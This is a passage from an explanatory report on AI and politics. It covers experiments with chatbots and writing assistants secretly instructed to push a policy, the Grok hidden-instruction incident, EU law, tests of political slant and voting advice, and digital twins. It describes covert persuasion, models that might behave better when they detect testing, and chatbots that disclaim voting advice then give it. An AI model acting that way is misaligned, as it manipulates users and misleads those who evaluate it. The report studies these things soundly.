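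Passing remarks seem to be a weak form of persuasion. The sentences that mentioned UBI totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for covert arguments received more than twice as many as those with the fewest, but their opinions did not shift more.

Part of the open chatbot's tenfold advantage may be due to timing, since the effects of persuasion fade. Participants answered the questions about UBI immediately after the open conversation, while the last covert remark might have been weeks old. Among people who had a conversation with an opening to bring up UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, almost three times the overall result. This group was not random, so the figure is only suggestive.

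A pilot on the same service gives stronger reason for concern. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. Half unknowingly got a version instructed to emphasise the benefits for mental health and leave out the harms, while the others got a balanced version. The one-sided chatbot moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the effect of the open conversation about UBI. The effect was still 0.10 three weeks later but had disappeared by the end of the study. For about eight weeks, people who had used the one-sided version were also less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

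So a covert chatbot can be effective once its subject comes up. The eight-week experiment mainly casts doubt on whether a company could change many minds by slipping remarks into conversations about something else. People who ask a chatbot directly about a policy give it a much better opportunity to persuade them. Only a minority of users do this, but that is still a large number of people. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, for a week in September 2026. Elections and voting accounted for about 0.5 per cent of American conversations, and politics, public policy and social issues for almost 6 per cent.

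### What one percentage point could do

A shift of one percentage point would decide only very close elections. Suppose 300,000 of a million voters use the same chatbot, and half of those users oppose a ballot measure that the company favours. If covert arguments persuade 1 in 100 of those opponents to change sides, the measure gains 1,500 votes and the opposition loses 1,500. The measure then passes if it would otherwise have lost by fewer than 3,000 votes, or 0.3 percentage points. Few elections are that close, but a company could attempt this in every one at almost no cost.

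The real effect on votes could also be larger than one point, or zero. The estimate had a standard error of 1.36 points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true shift of one point, the researchers would have needed a standard error of about 0.36 points (1 / 2.8). Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of participants, so they would have needed roughly 37,000 people, about 14.5 times the final sample of 2,566.

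Independent researchers could hardly collect 37,000 responses. Velez and colleagues sent invitations to almost five million voters to get 2,566 final responses. At the same rate, 37,000 would take about 72 million invitations, roughly twice the number of registered voters in the three states. A chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users could run the test on its own customers and learn, long before anyone else could, that its covert campaign was working.

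The experiment covered only one policy, on which opinions were easy to move, and took place outside an election. Paid participants held more conversations than they otherwise might have, and the researchers added features to steer them towards the economy, so ordinary users would probably see fewer arguments. But a determined company could argue more forcefully, use post-training as well as a system prompt, or continue for years. The covert effect was so small that the researchers cancelled a survey planned for four weeks after the last one, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

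On average, people in the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and more likely to be trying to persuade them, by about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, which could deter a company that depends on subscriptions from covert persuasion. But they trusted it as much as the other participants did and sent about as many messages, and a vague sense of bias is not enough to tell someone that the bias concerns basic income.

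### Slanted suggestions while people write

A writing assistant makes its suggestions when someone is already writing about politics, so it doesn't have to steer a conversation there. It also influences both the writer and whoever reads the result. If a resident uses one to write to an air-quality board, a slant in the suggestions may end up in the board's evidence under the resident's name.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an AI assistant that offered to complete their sentences. The researchers secretly instructed the assistant to favour one side. They inserted this instruction just before the writer's latest sentence each time the assistant made a suggestion, so it kept supporting that side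 even if the writer disagreed.

People were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good when their assistant favoured it, or bad when their assistant criticised it. They wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely by themselves, so they had not simply accepted the assistant's suggestions. Their opinions also changed, though by less. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone, a shift of about 0.2 standard deviations.

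Few of them noticed that the assistant was biased. Only 10 per cent of people whose opinion the assistant supported called its suggestions unbalanced. Among those whose opinion it opposed, 30 per cent did, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable.

A larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, found similar effects among 2,582 people. It covered topics including the death penalty, standardised tests in education and voting rights for people with criminal convictions. Attitudes shifted by about half a point on a five-point scale, according to *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a summary on the news aggregator Particle.news. If that figure is right, the effect was about as large as that of the open conversation about UBI. Digital Watch's *Biased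 AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that slanted suggestions also influenced people more than similar arguments presented as finished text. This may be because people are more easily convinced by sentences they think of as their own.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, also reported that most participants failed to notice the slant. The researchers warned some people beforehand that the assistant might be biased and told others afterwards that it had been. Neither reduced the shift in their attitudes, which surprised Williams-Ceci because such warnings often protect people from misinformation (Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*).

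Warnings may work better when a chatbot argues openly. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they had been led to see it as politically biased. A false accusation of bias could therefore also stop people from accepting a correct explanation.

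*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how even careful writers can be influenced. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they saw. Suppose a tenant who is undecided about rent control starts a letter to her city council. The assistant suggests a sentence about landlords who neglect repairs when rents are capped, and she accepts it because it seems true. It never suggests one about neighbours driven out by rent rises, which she would also have accepted. She believes every sentence in the letter, yet it opposes rent control largely because of what the assistant left out. She would have to think of the alternative herself, as with the missing exemption in the water-meter bill.

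These experiments probably overstate the effect of ordinary writing tools on people's opinions. The researchers chose the topics, made the assistants strongly one-sided and measured opinions soon after the writing task. A tool with a weaker slant would shift opinions less, and many people who use one to write emails never write about politics. The studies also provide no evidence that any company has deliberately slanted its writing assistant.

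### How users caught Grok

Hidden instructions in a commercial chatbot have come to light, but in a case that was unusually easy to detect. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to insert claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, from baseball to sinus treatments, as Velez and colleagues recount. It told some users that it had been "instructed by my creators" to accept the genocide as real, according to *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025).

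Grok answers questions publicly on the social network X, so thousands of people could see the strange replies, compare them and share screenshots. Some tested it deliberately, including the computer scientist Jennifer Golbeck, who posted a photograph from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about white genocide in South Africa. Her question had nothing to do with that subject, so the answer strongly suggested that somebody had changed the chatbot's instructions.

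Grok's own explanation was weaker evidence, since a model can generate a false explanation for its behaviour. But within about two days, xAI confirmed that someone, whom it did not name, had modified the system prompt without authorisation. The company promised closer monitoring and began publishing Grok's system prompts. In July, Grok praised Hitler in public replies. The prompts were public, so outsiders could see that xAI had recently instructed Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well supported. The company removed that instruction.

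People noticed the May change because it was clumsy. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, far fewer people would have seen the claims, and those who did would have had less reason to suspect a hidden order. In a private chatbot, each user would have seen only one odd answer. Publishing the system prompt would expose such an instruction, if the company actually uses the published text, but not a slant the company had trained into the model.

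### What European law prohibits

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2025, companies that break the ban have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

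The Act classes systems intended to influence an election, a referendum or people's voting behaviour as "high-risk" but does not ban them. Their providers will have to assess risks, keep technical documentation, make the systems log events automatically, and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for this category. Tools that only help organise a campaign, such as software that plans canvassers' routes, are exempt because voters never see their output.

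The word "intended" limits the category considerably. A party that offers a chatbot to argue for its candidate has plainly built a system to influence votes, and will have to meet all the duties. A company that secretly instructs its general assistant to favour a candidate will still describe it as a general assistant. Until somebody discovers the instruction, the company will have lighter obligations than the party that was open about its aim. The covert UBI chatbot might fall outside the category even after discovery, because it was designed to change opinions about a policy that was not on any ballot.

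Since August 2026, the Act has also required chatbots to make clear that they are AI unless this is obvious. The covert UBI chatbot would have met this requirement, since its users knew it was AI.

### How a regulator could prove a breach

A European regulator that suspected a popular chatbot of covertly arguing for a universal basic income (UBI) would find it far easier to examine what the chatbot writes than to measure its effect on users. Measuring the effect would be the hardest way to build a case, as the sample of 37,000 shows. In the American experiment, each person in the covert group had about 18 conversations that gave the chatbot an opening to discuss UBI, and it argued its assigned side in 1.2 of them, or about one in 15. Unmodified chatbots did so in only 0.01 conversations per person. In 200 test conversations about jobs and money, the regulator could expect about 13 such arguments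 from a chatbot with the hidden instruction and probably none from one without it.

Velez and colleagues recommend independent audits of this kind, in which testers repeat the same questions over time and look for answers that become more political. The audit needs few conversations only if the testers know which subject to check. Covering 500 subjects would take 100,000 conversations, though software could conduct them. A company could also recognise the testers' accounts and give them a version of the chatbot without the political bias, so the regulator would need to compare the results with conversations that real users had agreed to share.

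Test conversations can show that a chatbot has a slant, but not that anyone added it on purpose. To establish intent, the regulator would need the company's internal records: every version of the system prompt, who changed it and when, and any trials of how well it worked. A prompt that tells a chatbot to promote a policy and hide that it is doing so would be strong evidence of a deceptive technique. With a slanted writing assistant, the regulator could also look for the hidden line that appeared before each suggestion.

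The regulator would still have to prove the rest of the offence. It might argue that users could not make an informed decision because they mistook advocacy for neutral help. The company would reply that its arguments were accurate, that users could ignore them and that no one can identify anyone who changed their vote. The Act's wording leaves room for dispute about whether the aim of distorting behaviour is enough if the regulator cannot show that anyone's decision changed.

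Harm may be the hardest element to prove. The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, make clear that the company need not have intended the harm. But they refer mainly to people's health and financial interests, and a voter who comes to support a basic income has suffered no obvious harm to either. Because the ban also covers harm to groups, the regulator could argue that the electorate as a whole was harmed, especially if the campaign affected a close result. A court might accept this argument, but the Act's text does not settle the question.

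If a party had paid for the slant, another EU law might offer an easier case. Since October 2025, it has required political advertisements to carry a label identifying their sponsor. The regulator would have to show that the chatbot's remarks were advertising and that the party had paid for them, but not that they had changed anyone's mind.

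## Chatbots that advise voters, and tests for political slant

A chatbot can mislead voters even without hidden instructions. It may have little information about a small party, rely on outdated voting rules, or make a better case for one side than the other. Researchers and AI companies have built tests for political slant, but they disagree about what counts as an answer without slant.

### Dutch voters and the same two parties

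Before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested four well-known chatbots as voting advisers, using 1,500 fictitious voter profiles (Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns*, 2025). It compared their advice with that of Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established websites that match people's opinions with parties' positions. In more than 56 per cent of cases, the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first, and one chatbot did so in more than 80 per cent (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns*, 2025).

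Opinion polls gave those two parties just over a third of the vote, according to torre.news' *Dutch regulator issues AI election advice warning*. The difference doesn't prove a slant, because the invented voters may not have resembled the electorate. But the chatbots also almost never recommended certain parties, including the Christian Democratic CDA, even to a voter whose views matched the party's exactly, which is stronger evidence of a slant. The CDA later won 18 of the 150 seats. D66, a liberal party that the chatbots seldom put first, won the election.

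The right-wing PVV got 30 per cent of the chatbots' recommendations and the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA got 25 per cent, according to DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). A test that measured only left-right slant would have found little wrong, because the chatbots seem to have favoured the most prominent party on each side. Voters near the centre were therefore probably the most likely to get bad advice.

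Models have even less text to learn from about local elections. Before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, local media reported that AI voting aids had recommended parties that were not standing. One of these sites, keus.nl, ran on Claude, and its creator took it offline. The interior minister told parliament that even very strict instructions did not make such tools reliable, and that no Dutch body had the power to act against them (Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie)*, 2026).

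### Wrong answers about how to vote

American tests have found that chatbots often answer questions about elections badly, but the failure rate depends heavily on what testers count as a failure. When the company Forum AI tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, nearly 36 per cent of answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90 per cent failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The States United Democracy Center tested ChatGPT and Google's AI and found that the chatbots connected voters with authoritative election information less than half the time, a test that an answer can fail even if it gives the right deadline.

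Even without any political slant, a chatbot that gives the wrong deadline could help one side. If young people rely on chatbots more than older people do, and mostly support one party, that party will lose more votes when a chatbot gives a deadline that is a week too late.

### How many people ask

Most voters do not ask chatbots how to vote. In a Dutch survey reported by the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17.2 per cent of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to use AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9 per cent of those aged 55 and over.

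More people are using chatbots to learn about politics. Up to 13 per cent of eligible British voters did so around the 2024 general election, according to a figure cited in *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026). In May 2026, 15 per cent of registered American voters said they planned to get political information from chatbots, as reported in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026). Many others read AI summaries at the top of search results without choosing to consult AI.

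Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified 4.3 million chatbot conversations from three public collections and found political content in 3.9 per cent of them. In these, users mostly wanted information, a draft or help with a document, and few expressed an opinion. The collections are not a random sample of users, but they suggest that chatbots influence politics more often by explaining a benefit rule or a ballot measure than by recommending a party.

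Such explanations can be useful. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that chatbots increased voters' knowledge about as much as searching the internet did (*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*).

### What Gemini would have told German voters

The most detailed study of voting advice is also fairly encouraging. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) used survey answers from 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election to ask Google's Gemini 3 Flash which party each should have chosen. Gemini received each person's positions on taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate change, rated from 1 to 11, and the importance they gave each issue, rated from 1 to 5. It did not receive their age or education, but it did receive the party they had voted for. The researchers asked Gemini to base its advice on the positions and priorities, though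 the recorded vote may still have influenced some of it.

To judge the advice, the researchers calculated how well each party fitted each voter. They multiplied the distance between the voter and the party on each issue by the issue's importance, added up the results and made the total negative, so a perfect match scores zero and worse matches score lower. Party positions came from a survey of political scientists.

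Suppose a voter places herself at 9 on immigration, with an importance of 5, and at 4 on climate, with an importance of 2. Party A is at 10 on immigration and 9 on climate, and party B is at 8 and 5. Leaving taxes aside, A scores −(5 × 1 + 2 × 5) = −15 and B scores −(5 × 1 + 2 × 1) = −7, so B is the better match. Both parties are one point away from her on immigration, so a chatbot that compared them only on that issue would find a tie, and might name whichever party appeared more often in its training data.

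Gemini chose the best-matching party for just under 70 per cent of the voters. If they had followed its advice, just over half would have voted for a party closer to their views on the three issues, and about 12 per cent for one further away. About a third had already voted for the party it named. The predicted gain was 43 per cent larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most. Established voting advice websites mainly attract educated people who already follow politics, so a chatbot could help voters whom those websites miss.

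These gains partly result from the method. People also vote because of pensions, candidates or opposition to a government, and if the calculation leaves pensions out, someone who chose a party for its pension policy will appear to have made a mistake. Atkinson and Saproza therefore treat the gain as an initial test and don't conclude that all these people voted wrongly.

Gemini's errors also followed a pattern. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29 per cent of the voters, compared with about 19 per cent in the calculation and just under 15 per cent who had voted for it. It recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to under 2 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in the calculation. Most of the extra AfD voters should have got the Christian Democrats or the liberal FDP, and Gemini steered most of the missing Die Linke voters to the Social Democrats. As in the Netherlands, Gemini usually found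 the correct side of politics, left or right, but picked the wrong party on it.

Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in Gemini's training text, or that Gemini may rate the Christian Democrats as more moderate on immigration than the political scientists do, but they can't tell which. Conventional voting aids are not neutral either. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research on the Swiss site Smartvote in which small changes to the questions, the weights or the measure of distance substantially altered the recommendations. But such sites usually publish their methods, so a party that thinks its result is unfair can redo the calculation.

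### Why questionnaires mislead

The oldest way to test a model for slant is to give it a questionnaire designed for people. The best known, the Political Compass, has 62 statements on subjects such as taxation and punishment. Respondents must agree or disagree with each, and the website uses their answers to place them on a left–right axis and an authoritarian–libertarian axis. Researchers often have to instruct a chatbot to choose an option, because it would otherwise decline.

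In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Paul Röttger and colleagues showed that models' answers depended on whether and how the researchers forced them to choose, and on how they worded the statements. The answers changed again when the models could respond at length. A model that ticks "agree" beside a statement in favour of higher taxes might still explain both sides fairly when a user asks about taxes, and a model with balanced test answers might write better speeches for one party.

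Questionnaires are cheap and easy to repeat, which makes them useful for detecting changes between versions of a model. However, they measure which of four answers a chatbot would choose, which few users ask about.

### Grading open answers

OpenAI cites this weakness as a reason for its own test, described in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). The test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with each of the five written from a different political perspective. On the American border, the neutral question asks about security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The most liberal question calls border policy "racist", and the most conservative one says the country is "being invaded". Ideally, the chatbot's facts and coverage would stay the same across all five.

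A second model grades the answers from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. It looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. The older models' worst scores were 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5 scored about 30 per cent lower. Emotionally charged questions produced more bias than calm ones, and charged liberal questions produced the most.

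OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias. That rate covers all answers, including those unrelated to politics. If 4 per cent of answers concerned politics, the rate among those could be as high as 0.25 per cent, or 1 in 400. Zu cites a figure of 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025, and 0.01 per cent of that is 1.8 million.

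OpenAI's test leaves out answers based on web search, which voters need for anything recent. The company wrote the standard of objectivity, the reference answers and the grading instructions, and used its own model to grade the answers. An outsider with a different idea of objectivity would have to regrade them.

### A pair of prompts

Some political slants can't be seen in a single answer. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the company's method of requesting the same task from opposing political perspectives and comparing the two results.

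Suppose a tester asks a chatbot for a 300-word case for capping rents and, in a separate conversation, for a 300-word case against. The chatbot makes the case for a cap but answers the other request with a paragraph about how complicated housing is. It clearly fails the test. Given the same two requests, another chatbot writes two accurate and courteous essays, and a grader who reads each one separately is satisfied with both.

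| | Case for a cap | Case against a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness when read alone (out of 10) | 9 | 9 |
| Factual errors | 0 | 0 |
| Arguments | 3 | 3 |
| Arguments supported by a study or figure | 3 | 1 |
| Sentences that concede a point to the other side | 1 | 4 |

The essays are clearly unequal when read side by side, and the grader might give the pair 3 out of 10 for even-handedness. A landlord who asked for the second essay would never see the first, so he would have no reason to complain.

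The result from one pair could be due to chance, so the tester repeats the requests 100 times. If the case for a cap comes out stronger in 52 pairs, chance is still a good explanation. It is a very poor explanation for 70 pairs, because a fair coin gives 70 or more heads in fewer than one in 10,000 sets of 100 tosses.

Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, from essays to jokes. In November 2025, the scores for even-handedness were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. The companies have all released newer models since, so these scores are more useful for illustrating the method than for judging today's chatbots. The test also measured how often answers acknowledged opposing views, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did so in only 46 per cent of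 cases.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. Anthropic checked the grading by having GPT-5 grade some of the same answers, and the two models agreed on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time. Human graders agreed only 85 per cent of the time in a similar exercise. The agreement between models is reassuring, but both could miss the same biases.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that, when grading, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair that Claude failed, where both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. GPT-5 would therefore probably have graded the rent essays more leniently. A company could raise its score considerably by choosing the more lenient grader.

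Paired prompts also miss whatever both answers leave out. If neither essay mentions building more homes, the pair can still score 10 out of 10, even though the voter might have preferred that policy to the ones described. Anthropic's test mainly covered American politics and assessed only one reply per conversation. Two-sided pairs suit a country with two large parties, but they would not have exposed the neglect of the CDA. A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

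### Who is asking, and what the model has to go on

Real users reveal things about themselves that a standard test leaves out. During the 2024 American presidential campaign, Sarah Cen and other researchers collected some 16 million answers from chatbots. They found that cues in the prompt, such as who the user is, could change the answers (Fortune, 2025). A chatbot could therefore pass every paired test with anonymous prompts and still tell Republicans and Democrats what each wants to hear.

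Peters and colleagues varied the evidence instead. In May and June 2026, they gave three models short statements of parties' positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections and asked what each party thought. In the German part, the models scored 98 per cent for impartiality but 85 per cent for conveying how certain the evidence was. When given two contradictory passages, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6 Flash often picked the first and ignored the conflict. When given no evidence, GPT-5.4 always declined to answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen said the information was missing but then frequently answered from memory.

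Claude got 93 per cent of those answers from memory right, so they would usually have helped a voter. But a party can change its policy after a model's training ends, and an outdated answer from memory will sound just as confident as a correct one.

### Asking users from both parties

A model that grades another model's answers may fail to detect political slant that voters perceive. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Both Democrats and Republicans perceived this slant, though Republicans thought it was stronger.

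The most persuasive part of the result is that members of both parties saw a left-wing slant. If only Republicans had seen it, they might simply have disliked the answers. The researchers also found that a small change to the prompt could make many models seem more neutral to users and increase users' trust in them, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

Ratings measure how slanted an answer seems, however, and a true statement can seem slanted to someone who finds it unwelcome. Users also can't object to a missing argument if they don't know it is missing. In the experiments with slanted writing assistants, most people failed to notice that the suggestions favoured one side. If companies trained their models only to please raters from both parties, the models might learn to avoid any fact that annoys either party.

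### Where to put zero

All these tests need a standard of neutrality. In the paired method, neutrality means treating two sides equally, and in the user ratings, it means that people perceive no lean. Three other possible standards are the midpoint between the parties, the median voter's opinion, and the evidence.

The midpoint between two parties is simple to calculate, but either party can move it. Suppose one party stands at 3 and the other at 7 on a scale of immigration policy from 0 (open) to 10 (closed), so the midpoint is 5. If the second party moves to 10, the midpoint becomes 6.5, and a chatbot that stays at 5 now looks biased towards the first party, although no voter has changed their mind and no new facts have emerged. A party could pull every "neutral" chatbot towards itself by becoming more extreme. In the Netherlands, which has 15 parties in parliament, it isn't clear which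 two to measure between.

The median voter is the person with half the electorate on either side. Treating that person's views as neutral prevents parties from moving the neutral point by themselves, and it has some democratic appeal. But majorities can be wrong about facts, such as whether crime is rising, and a chatbot that repeated their mistake could not help correct it. A chatbot held to this standard would also have to give different answers on abortion in Poland and in Sweden, and would always treat a minority's view as a deviation.

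Evidence is the best standard for factual questions. If research supports one side, treating both sides equally is misleading. Many economists think that rent caps reduce the supply of housing, so a chatbot that followed the research might well write a stronger case against caps than for them. The explanation for the lopsided result in the paired test would then depend on which essay was stronger. But evidence about supply can't determine how to weigh a sitting tenant's security against a newcomer's chance of finding a flat.

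A sensible compromise is for a chatbot to follow the evidence on questions of fact and set out the main positions on questions of value. This is close to Anthropic's guidelines, under which Claude should be factually accurate and offer several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Someone must still decide which questions are settled, and that is often what the political dispute is about.

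### Whether neutrality is possible

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues argue that no model can be fully neutral, because a model's training text, design and exchanges with users all carry biases, and people disagree about what neutrality means. Even a refusal to discuss abortion has political effects, because it leaves the user's existing beliefs in place.

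Anthropic wants Claude to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, but neutral wording can affect parties unequally. Peters and colleagues found that models tended to soften parties' language, especially the AfD's. The result improved when the researchers removed the party's name, so the models were reacting partly to the label. Restating a programme in calm prose may remove what distinguishes a radical party, though it takes little away from a moderate one. But quoting the radical party faithfully spreads its rhetoric. The evidence of softening is tentative, because it relies on models as judges and they disagreed most on this question.

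Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose ways to approximate it. A chatbot can decline a question, present a range of reasonable views, or state its slant. A developer can publish how it built and instructed the system. A society can also rely on several chatbots with different slants, as it does with newspapers. This works only if people know the slants and consult more than one chatbot, and the habit of using a single assistant for everything makes that less likely.

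The impossibility argument is sound within its limits, but it does not excuse a slant that companies could remove. Even without a complete theory of neutrality, it is clear that giving three studies for one side and one for the other is unequal, and that a voting adviser should sometimes recommend the CDA to people who agree with it.

### Retraining, refusing and showing several views

Companies can reduce some slants through post-training. Anthropic rewards Claude for answers that fit a set of written traits, including that nobody should be able to identify it as conservative or liberal. It also puts instructions about even-handedness in the system prompt, a step it describes as helpful but not foolproof. A company that trains its model against its own test can expect better scores, but the test then becomes weaker evidence about the model's slant on anything it doesn't cover. Outsiders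 can check for slant with new questions.

A chatbot needs reliable documents to answer questions about a small party's new manifesto, because retraining will not give it that knowledge. *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, reports a randomised experiment with Californian voters. Those who used a chatbot with access to the official guide to the 2024 ballot measures became better at answering in-depth questions about the measures than those who used a conventional digital guide. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a similar guide built on data from the nonpartisan site Ballotpedia. Its users chose candidates closer to their own policy views and felt less hostility towards the other party.

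The Dutch authority instead called on companies to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice. A firm refusal prevents bad recommendations, but Claude and ChatGPT frequently say they can't give voting advice and then suggest a party or candidate anyway, according to Tech Policy Press. For practical questions, a link to the official website is a better kind of refusal. In February 2026, Google's AI suddenly began giving only links for some election queries, CyberScoop reported.

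The German results suggest that people with little interest in politics have the most to gain from a chatbot's voting advice, and would therefore lose the most if chatbots refused to give it. People who follow politics will find a voting aid or read the manifestos. A ban on all voting advice would protect less interested voters from Gemini's excess of AfD recommendations, but it would also take away the majority of its recommendations, which were sound.

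Showing several options preserves more of the benefit. A chatbot could list the five closest parties, say where each agrees and disagrees with the voter, and link to the relevant passages in their manifestos. In the example with parties A and B, the voter would see that they are equally close to her on immigration but far apart on climate. For ballot measures, University of Chicago researchers have built a chatbot with one mode that argues against the user's position and another that asks what would change the user's mind. They are still testing whether it helps, according to UChicago News' *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* Somebody still has to decide how many parties to list, but a voter can more easily ask about a missing party if the chatbot shows how it made the selection.

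### The American rules on "unbiased" AI

On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Under the order, US federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be truthful about facts, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan tools, and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

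Contracts must require suppliers that break the principles and fail to correct the problem to pay for removing their systems. The order allows for technical limits and lets companies meet the transparency requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must obtain basic documents about each model, such as its terms of use and a summary of its capabilities and limits, and users must have a way to report answers that break the principles. The guidance doesn't set a passing score for any test of political slant.

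Much of this is reasonable. An official who asks a chatbot to summarise public comments needs a summary without a hidden political slant, whichever party is in power. Disclosing system prompts would also help expose deliberate slants like those in Grok. A government is entitled to choose what it buys, and the order says that the federal government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

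The order is less neutral when it defines what it opposes. It names one ideology, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), describes it as a threat to reliable AI, and associates it with concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. It cites real failures, including an image generator that changed the race of historical figures, but gives no example of a right-wing slant. Researchers disagree about how far discrimination explains differences in outcomes such as mortgage approvals. If an agency asks a model about those differences, the truth-seeking principle requires the model to report the evidence, including studies that find discrimination. A company worried about its contract might train the model to play down those studies, because officials are more likely to complain about an answer that sounds like DEI.

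A government that defines neutrality can therefore create a slant without ordering one. The slant could also reach the public, since companies often sell the same underlying model to agencies and ordinary users. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its even-handedness scores as the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". The timing doesn't show that the pressure changed Claude's answers, and companies had a good reason to act anyway, given the perceived left-wing slant that Westwood and his colleagues measured. But a later administration could keep the order's structure and name a different ideology, which would give companies a reason to adjust their models in the other direction.

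The Dutch government has traditionally stayed out of voting aids to remain neutral in elections, but in March 2026 the interior minister was considering whether the government should help ensure the aids are reliable. Tech Policy Press proposes independent audits under a politically independent agency or, where none exists, by universities and civil society groups. An auditor could publish how far a chatbot's answers lie from the parties' midpoint, from the median voter and from the research, so it would not have to choose a single zero point. It could also publish how often the chatbot recommends each party to people who share that party's views.

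## AI models that vote for citizens or draft their joint statements

In 2018, the researcher César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy", in which software would learn what each citizen wants and help them take part in far more decisions. Each citizen would have a digital twin, a model built to predict that person's political choices and, in some proposals, to vote for them. Other researchers give AI a smaller role, in which citizens write down their own views and a model drafts a statement that the whole group can support. Both approaches could bring more people into politics, but they rely on predictions of what people want, and errors in those predictions can change the result.

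### How to build a digital twin

Voters in an election choose between bundles of policies. In 2022, a Brazilian who wanted both Lula da Silva's minimum-wage policy and Jair Bolsonaro's privatisations had to give up one of them. A direct vote on each policy would avoid this, but few people have time to study dozens of proposals. To solve this, Hidalgo proposes giving every citizen a software representative, unlike Gaitana IA, which was one candidate for everybody. Each representative would cast only its owner's vote.

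The most detailed test of the idea is a doctoral thesis by Gudiño-Rosero (2026), *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*. One of its studies, co-written with Hidalgo, uses data from a website where 267 volunteers compared policies during the 2022 election. They made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies. The list of 67 policies came mostly from the two main candidates' programmes.

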